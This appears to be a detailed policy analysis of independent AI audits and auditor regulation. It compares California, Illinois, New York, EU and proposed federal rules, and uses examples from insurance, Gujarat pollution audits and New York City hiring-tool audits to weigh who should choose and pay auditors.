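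The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption. Under the version described in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. By January 2026, the presumption was gone from the list of provisions in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), although a cost estimate, apparently left over from the earlier version, still mentioned it. The analysis gives no reason for the change. Objections to immunity probably contributed, since the Consumer Attorneys still opposed the bill. TechNet, an industry group that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives."

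When someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, according to the final text of California's SB 813 in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The current clause came from amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which was prepared for a July 1 hearing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9.

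This clause makes it harder to argue that a court should ignore an audit and prevents a defendant from claiming that an audit is conclusive. If the Consumer Attorneys were right about existing law, the clause adds very little for a developer with a favorable audit. A law firm writing on Mondaq considers the phrase's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The law also does not keep an unfavorable audit report from plaintiffs.

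The clause applies only to an audit that follows a standard "identified under" the law, and the state has yet to identify one. In the June version, a seven-member commission would have written a basic standard and an advanced one. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise to judge AI in fields as different as health care and finance. The signed law has no commission, and the Government Operations Agency must instead consider existing standards and convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The clause also doesn't specify that an independent verification organization (IVO) must perform the audit, so it isn't clear that hiring one would help a provider in court more than hiring another competent auditor.

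The supporters also gave up certification. Early versions of the bill let private verifiers certify a model and later withdraw the certificate, while the signed law only lets the state recognize an auditor's expertise. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate if the payment doesn't depend on the result, and it must stay free of the company's control. It also has to report each year on its methods and on changes to its funding. BSA, a software industry group, criticized the bill for setting few objective minimum qualifications for these organizations.

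### The auditor registry and its deadlines

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates auditors more broadly. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework would probably qualify, because California's SB 53 requires the developer to comply with that framework. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon might not qualify. The title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading, because neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

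Registered auditors can't take on an audit if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment, and they can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from working there for 12 months afterward. The final rule is much weaker, because an auditor who hopes to join the company next year already has a reason to please it. According to Mondaq, auditors also can't evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

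The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports a Government Operations Agency estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If registration fees had to cover the lower figure and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year and would pass some of that on in the price of audits.

On September 18, Newsom moved two of the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

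| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the auditor registry | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors | January 1, 2029 | No change |

The order sets a deadline of December 1, 2027 for the registry, though the Mondaq summary gives both that date and May 1, 2027. The order also called for recommendations by November 16, 2026 on whether to require some audits.

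### The case for licensed private verifiers

SB 813 draws on *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), in which Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments create a market in regulation. The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for commercial drones. It would license private regulators that could show how they would achieve that result, and require each AI company to hire one of them. Companies could choose their regulator, and the government would withdraw the license of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

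Clark and Hadfield argue that legislatures and agencies lack the technical knowledge to write good detailed rules for AI and can't update them quickly. Companies have the knowledge, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear. In a regulatory market, elected officials would set the acceptable level of risk, and competing specialists would have a financial reason to find cheaper and better ways to meet it. Hadfield is now one of four experts advising Newsom on the executive order, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

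Under Fathom's proposal, by contrast, AI companies would join voluntarily and get partial protection from liability in return, according to the policy analyst Keller Scholl in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Fathom argues that licensed verifiers can adapt their oversight as the technology changes, and compares them to the private bodies behind American accounting standards and the LEED certificate for buildings. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, believes independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" from politics.

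The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, made a related argument that technical rules written into a statute may be obsolete before they take effect. This is a good reason to leave testing methods to specialists, but it doesn't settle whether the audited company should be able to choose which specialists it uses.

### Competition on speed and price

Scholl argues that verifiers would meet the government's minimum rules as quickly and cheaply as they could, because that is what their clients want. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused a package the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government recognition, as IVOs would, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten the agencies' survival. An agency that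 insisted on strict ratings would have lost business at once.

Customers won't necessarily stop AI companies from choosing lenient verifiers. People buying a building want strict fire inspections because their own property could burn, but Scholl argues that some buyers of AI would prefer a lightly checked model, since other people would bear much of the harm from an accident. He also says that assigning verifiers at random would stop companies from shopping for an easy one, but would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

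The threat of losing its license gives a verifier a financial reason to be strict only if the expected loss exceeds the extra profit from easy checks. Suppose easy checks bring in $2 million more profit a year, and the license is worth $30 million. Strict checks are the better choice only if easy ones create more than a 1 in 15 chance per year of losing the license. That is plausible for travel chatbots, because users would soon complain about bad advice. But if the verifier would lose its license only after a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $30,000 a year. Clark and Hadfield's market is therefore much more convincing for frequent, measurable harms than for the rare disasters that worry many supporters of AI audits.

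Supporters of licensed verifiers can reply that the rating agencies never faced this kind of oversight. When Congress set up a registration system for them in 2006, it barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating the substance of their ratings or methods. A regulator that compared ratings with defaults might have caught careless agencies sooner, though many of the worst loans failed too late for this to prevent the crisis.

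SB 813's payment rule stops a company from paying extra for a favorable result, but the company can still hire a different verifier the next year. The weaker legal credit in the signed law probably does more to discourage superficial audits. Under the March 2025 version, every valid certificate gave the same defense, so a company had good reason to buy the cheapest. Under the signed law, a court can give a superficial audit very little weight, so hiring an easy verifier is worth less to the company. The weaker credit also gives companies less reason to hire a verifier at all.

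### Evidence from cybersecurity and other fields

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is a useful precedent. If hackers steal personal data and the victims sue a company for inadequate security, the company has an affirmative defense if its security program reasonably conformed to a recognized standard. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut passed a weaker one the same year, which protects such companies only from punitive damages.

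These laws are poor evidence that legal credit changes what companies do. The research lacks good comparisons of Ohio companies with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the law, and few court decisions apply the defense. Many companies would have followed the same standards anyway because customers or insurers demanded it. The Ohio law also doesn't require an outside audit, so even a clear increase in compliance would be weak evidence about demand for auditors.

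Texas takes a similar approach to AI. Under a law that took effect in January 2026, a company can defend itself against state penalties if it discovers a violation through its own testing or substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risk. This credit is stronger than California's, but it protects a company only from the state, and internal testing can be enough to earn it.

The federal SAFETY Act of 2002 is better evidence that companies will submit to an outside review in return for a large and predictable benefit. A company that sells anti-terrorism products can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review them. If the department approves, the law limits the company's liability after an attack to a set amount of insurance. The department has approved hundreds of products, although this doesn't show that the products became safer. Research on environmental audits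 also suggests that companies respond to large benefits, since immunity seemed to matter more than keeping reports out of court. A strong benefit can probably attract companies, but there is almost no evidence that one as weak as SB 813's will.

### How an insurer would price an audit

An insurer can reward an audit without any change in the law, but only if the audit helps it predict claims. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 models have a serious fault, and an audit finds 40 of the 50. Suppose that a faulty model has a 10 percent chance per year of causing a $10 million claim, that a sound model has a 1 percent chance, and that the insurer adds 40 percent to its expected claims to cover its expenses and profit.

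| What the insurer knows | Expected claims | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | $550,000 | $770,000 |
| Clean report | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| Clean report, but providers can hide half of the bad findings | $437,500 | $612,500 |
| The audit found a fault and the provider fixed it | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| The audit found a fault and the provider left it | $1 million | $1.4 million |

A provider that doesn't know whether its model is faulty has a 60 percent chance of a clean report. If it would never fix a fault, its average premium with an audit is still $770,000, because the higher premium after a bad report cancels out the discount for a clean one. If it would fix any fault, its average premium falls to $266,000, and the $504,000 it saves could pay for a $300,000 audit and a fairly cheap repair. Accurate pricing therefore rewards providers that act on audit findings. The third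 row shows why an insurer should care about an auditor's right to disclose redactions, since hidden findings raise the premium after a clean report by $262,500.

Real insurers know much less than this one. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined policies that insurers had filed with state regulators. Premiums depended heavily on a company's size, with adjustments for its security, and some insurers had relied on competitors' prices because they had so little data. AI insurers have even fewer past claims to learn from. Refusing coverage may be more effective than offering discounts. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many cyber insurers stopped covering companies that lacked multi-factor authentication, a second check when someone logs in.

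### AI policies and exclusions in 2026

Many insurers have responded to AI by limiting coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some of its policies, which would bar claims arising from almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. An exclusion that applies to every customer gives a company no reason to buy an audit, because an audit wouldn't restore the coverage.

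A few specialists sell the missing coverage, and they do examine the product first. Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, does its own technical review before providing coverage. Armilla, whose policies are backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model before covering it and can pay out if the model later performs much worse than it did then. The insurer or its partner does this work for its own benefit, so the customer may have no report to show anyone else.

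The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company comes closest to requiring a third-party audit. It links its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and outside auditors check whether agents meet it. In February 2026, the voice AI company ElevenLabs announced coverage on this basis. The underwriting company both promotes the standard and arranges the insurance, so it gains from a larger market for both. But it loses business if insurers pay too many claims on agents that passed, so it has a reason to keep the standard strict that an ordinary auditor doesn't have.

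These policies mostly cover particular products and agents. No publicly known policy requires the developer of a leading general-purpose model to undergo the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend. The coverage may also be too small to change such a developer's behavior. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of coverage for AI risks, though one of its sources said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3 percent of a $10 billion accident, so an insurer that demanded an audit would pay for only a small part of the harm.

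## Compulsory audits, and who picks and pays the auditor

When the law requires a provider to have an audit, the provider decides only which audit to buy. If it also chooses the auditor, it will usually gain most from the cheapest audit the law accepts.

The table below shows how much this matters. It covers the earlier audits that lower the probability of a $10 billion accident, for a developer that bears 5 percent of the harm, and adds a token audit that finds nothing.

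| Audit | Cost | Value to society | Value to the developer | Developer's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Narrow | $1 million | $6 million | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Standard | $2 million | $10 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Deep | $5 million | $15 million | $750,000 | $4.25 million |

Without a legal duty, the developer buys none of these audits. If any audit satisfies the law, the developer buys the token one, and society is $100,000 worse off. If the law requires at least the narrow audit, society gains $5 million after costs, and if it requires the deep one, society gains $10 million. The penalty also has to be large enough, because a developer with a 50 percent chance of paying a $1 million fine would rather risk the fine than buy the narrow audit.

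Letting the provider choose can weaken an audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has an 80 percent chance of finding a serious fault in a model. If the state assigns the auditor, the model has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the provider can privately sound out five auditors, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will miss the fault, and the provider can hire that one.

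### Five sets of rules

Only one American state has made audits compulsory for developers of advanced AI. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the recommendations California's expert panel published on November 18, 2026. The three American acts define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

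| Rule | Who is bound | What outsiders examine | Who selects them | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own safety framework | The developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | Nothing compulsory, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved | The developer, if it uses any | The same amounts, for failing to disclose |
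| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The model's systemic risks, with two exceptions | The provider | For breaching the AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance with the developer's own framework | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
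| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also whether the framework and practices are adequate | The assessor must be a federally licensed IVO | The same |
| California panel (recommendations) | AI companies | Models, throughout training, development and deployment | Possibly the state | For the legislature to set |

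#### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July, after it passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law made Illinois the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, such as danger thresholds, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use, but it doesn't say how strict the framework must be. A developer can therefore pass by following a weak framework, but risks a penalty whenever it falls short of a demanding one. However, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and may recommend improvements.

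Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But a developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year. The Act also requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards," which has little force as long as nobody has agreed on such standards for frontier AI.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Act entitles the attorney general only to the redacted report, so if the attorney general suspects that a redaction hides a violation, the state will have to get the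 full text some other way.

The fines are small for these companies. The large provider in the earlier examples earns $100 million a day, so it earns the maximum first fine in about 15 minutes. A missing report would be embarrassing, however, because everyone knows which companies should have published one. The audit is also annual rather than tied to a release, so it need not cause expensive delays that would make a developer resist it. But customers may use a new model for months before an auditor looks at it.

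#### New York

New York's RAISE Act does not require audits. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and, with each new model, state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The disclosure requirement may still create some demand for audits, because buyers no longer have to guess whether a company that doesn't mention outside evaluators used any.

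The legislature narrowed the Act after Governor Kathy Hochul objected that its obligations were too broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication requirements, but it isn't clear that this power lets the office order audits.

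#### The European Union

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't require outside evaluators. The Code of Practice adds that requirement for companies that sign it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

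Signatories to the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. They can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already gone through the Code's assessment. They can also skip it if they searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

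The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a provider can affect whether its search for one succeeds. Few good evaluators would accept a low fee and two days of access. The European Commission can partly remedy this by evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so, for example when a provider's information is insufficient. A provider that expects this has less reason to choose a lenient evaluator.

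#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would go further than Illinois for the largest companies. Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its framework. For very large developers, an IVO would also assess whether the framework, the governance and the handling of known risks are good enough, so they could no longer pass just by following a weak framework.

A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model would seem to meet the standard. But two honest IVOs could easily disagree about the chance of harm, and a developer would prefer the more optimistic IVO.

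The bill tries to discourage IVOs from being too optimistic by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified fall short. Revocation could come before any accident, so the threat is stronger than one that depends on a rare disaster. An IVO keeps its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This exception is fair, but it also gives IVOs a reason to protect themselves by making very long lists of recommendations. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, supports this bill partly because of the power to revoke licenses.

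The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would also be much harder for developers to ignore than the Illinois fine. If a court treated a missing audit as a continuing violation, a year without one could cost a developer $365 million.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). In September, OpenAI supported the bill's compulsory audits without endorsing the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill expires with the current Congress in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But two of the three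 speakers at a December panel doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The bill could also weaken state audit laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding third-party audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan instead proposed a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place, but she has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

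It may be hard to tell which law is more protective. A developer with $60 million of revenue and $1.5 billion of AI spending over three years would need an audit under the FRONTIER Act but not in Illinois. A developer with $600 million of yearly revenue and $800 million of AI spending over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the FRONTIER Act. To prevent duplicate audits, Illinois lets a developer comply with SB 315 by complying with a federal rule that the state has recognized, if that rule requires an equivalent or stricter audit.

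#### California

California's panel recommends that the state, not the companies, set the baseline that auditors apply, according to Random Lengths News. It also recommends licensing auditors, which would build on the recognition of IVOs under SB 813, and revoking the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the panel wants the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and its members can introduce bills from December 7.

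### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pick and pay an auditor comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to be audited yearly, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

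The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system with these features:

- the auditor was assigned at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent technicians repeated some of the auditor's measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

At the other plants, which kept the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but the technicians' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many auditors reported readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't.

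Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful only under the new one, so the gain in truthfulness came from the arrangement rather than from more honest auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. That matters for California, whose panel has suggested that the state consider assigning auditors but would apparently still have companies pay them.

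AI audits have the same conflict of interest. An AI provider, like a factory owner, wants a favorable report and can hire a different auditor next year. If anything, the auditor's temptation to be lenient is greater in AI, because auditing an AI system takes more judgment than measuring smokestack emissions, and a lenient judgment is harder to expose than a false reading.

Repeat checks are less useful for AI audits than they were in Gujarat, where a technician could expose a false report with one new measurement. If an AI model's fault appears in 1 of every 1,000 refund conversations, a second team that tries 100 conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of finding it. It would cost a regulator less to check whether the first auditor ran the tests it described and scored them correctly. This would catch an auditor who invented results, but not one who chose easy tests.

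Random assignment would also be harder with about ten large AI developers than with hundreds of factories. An auditor who can measure dust at one plant can do so at another, but an expert in biological weapons may know little about monitoring AI agents. The state could instead draw at random from the few auditors qualified in each subject. The same auditors would then return to the same companies quite often, but no company could decide whether they did.

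### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 makes bias audits of hiring tools compulsory, but its coverage is unclear and its enforcement is weak. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers must have their tools audited for racial and gender bias every year and publish a summary. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to candidates that the law requires. The researchers couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer could therefore decide, after an unfavorable audit, that the law doesn't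 apply to it.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the audits. They concluded that the law had not created an effective system, partly because its definitions were vague and auditors had trouble getting data from employers and the vendors of the tools. The law also has no pass mark, so an employer can publish evidence of bias and keep using the tool, although it may then face a discrimination suit under other laws.

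The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about the tools in two years, and three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's help line failed to reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

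Complaints are a poor way to enforce an audit law, because a job candidate usually can't tell that an algorithm rejected them, and an AI provider's customer would rarely know that the provider's auditor had skipped a test. An agency has to look for violations itself, with staff who understand the audits.

Coverage should be less of a problem for frontier AI. A state can fairly easily establish whether a developer has more than $500 million in revenue. Computing power is harder to measure from outside, but the leading developers can hardly deny that they train frontier models. A state also has about ten companies to watch instead of thousands. Illinois should therefore get far more reports than New York City did, but that doesn't mean the reports will be good.

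### Ways to pay an auditor

#### The developer pays

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The evaluators will test Anthropic's newest models, their alignment and their safeguards. Anthropic will fund the work directly, but said in its announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist.

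Anthropic's reservation is justified, because Accenture is also a customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An unfavorable report could hurt a supplier Accenture depends on and possibly worsen the terms Accenture gets. Illinois bars auditors with a "financial interest" in the developer but doesn't define the phrase, so it's unclear whether a very large customer could do the state's compulsory audit.

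In other industries, letting companies choose and pay the firms that assess them has contributed to serious failures. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and the auditor failed to stop an accounting fraud that destroyed the company the following year. The credit rating agencies, which sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid, did similar damage on a larger scale. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Conflicts of interest were only one cause, and the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

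In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to many of these securities. The final law replaced this with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted an assignment system. Companies that benefit from choosing their own auditors may therefore be able to resist change even after a disaster.

#### Donors pay

METR accepts no fees from the companies it assesses, and its donors have recently been generous. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' cooperation. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's auditor registry law, asked what evaluators avoid saying to be let back in, Jefferson Public Radio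 reports.

Requiring audits by law reduces this pressure only partly, because a company can still replace one auditor with another. Giving a particular auditor a right of access would reduce it more. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September suggesting that companies give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. A group that kept quiet about a fault would then risk embarrassment if another group reported it.

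Donors can also lose interest or have their own opinions about AI. Free audits work reasonably well for a few companies with a few visible risks, but a state can't sensibly base a permanent legal duty on donations.

#### A common fund pays

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that companies would pay into, with an independent nonprofit selecting and paying the assessors. Each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million a year, and the amount wouldn't depend on what the assessors found. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest much more, $200 million a year, though it isn't clear how much of that will pay for evaluation.

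Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. This would make it quick to set up, but its founders would be companies it is supposed to assess. A larger problem is that a company unhappy with its assessors could stop contributing to a voluntary fund. A law making contributions compulsory would solve this, and would also stop companies from leaving others to pay. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period, so that none became too dependent on one company.

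A government could instead pay for audits out of taxes. Auditors would then not depend on the companies for money, but a legislature that disliked a report could cut their budget. A fixed levy on developers, paid automatically into an audit fund, seems safer.

#### The state assigns and the company pays

California's panel recommends that the state consider assigning auditors and add a surcharge to the fees companies pay the auditors. The surcharge would fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service, so it would not make the auditors more independent.

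A 20 percent surcharge on audits could make them worse by giving companies one more reason to choose a cheaper one. It would add $20,000 to the price of a $100,000 audit and $1 million to the price of a $5 million one. A levy on revenue could raise the same money without this effect.

Having the state assign auditors is probably the most valuable part of the panel's proposal, but the Gujarat trial suggests fixing the fee as well. If a company could still negotiate the fee with its assigned auditor, it might offer more to one that asked fewer questions. State officials could also send a hostile auditor to a company they disliked. Drawing the auditor at random from a published list would limit that power, and the company could be allowed to reject one name for a stated conflict of interest.

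### Small firms, scarce auditors and form-filling

A developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on a $500,000 audit, and the small provider in the earlier examples, with revenue of $3.65 million, would be exempt. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state requirements are especially expensive for smaller businesses and could lead some to withdraw from a state, but this objection has little force against the Illinois audit.

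A company exempted for its low revenue can still build a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting spending as well as revenue, but it would not cover a developer with no customers either. A strict duty could also lead a provider to leave the market, as Tsoy warns about upstream standards in general, but a yearly audit of a company's own framework is unlikely to cost that much.

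Auditors are scarce, but annual audits of a few companies don't need many. If ten developers each needed the same 24 person-months of work as Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, 20 full-time evaluators could do all the audits. Illinois developers have until 2028 to find them. California's plan to test models throughout their development would need far more people, 80 if each developer had four important models a year and each model needed the same amount of work. Evaluators would also need more kinds of expertise, from cybersecurity to mental health, according to guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

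Compulsory audits can increase the supply of auditors, because people are more willing to train for a job when they can expect steady work. But if the law takes effect long before there are enough competent auditors, companies will hire whoever is available, and regulators will find it hard to reject them. It would be better to start with the largest developers and a few important risks, and to add others as the number of competent auditors grows.

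The objection about form-filling is more serious. Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations assessed only because the law requires it are more likely to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, sees strong legal requirements as a way to stop companies from testing their models just for show.

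Both could be right, because a duty affects careful and careless developers differently. Suppose that, without a duty, two of ten developers buy the deep audit from the first table and the other eight buy nothing. They spend $10 million in total, and society gets $30 million of value. If a duty leads all ten to buy the narrow audit, including the two that used to do more, they still spend $10 million in total, but society gets $60 million of value. A duty can therefore be worthwhile even if it makes the best developers less careful, as long as the minimum audit finds real faults. If all ten bought the token audit instead, society would lose the original $30 million of value and gain none.

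The example assumes that all ten developers are equally dangerous. If most of the risk came from the two that had been buying deep audits, the duty could make society less safe. A law can reduce this danger by demanding more from the leading developers, as the FRONTIER Act does, and by making it easy to see which developers exceed the minimum. Illinois requires each report to describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. Customers could then tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, and a developer that paid for more than the law required could show them that it had.
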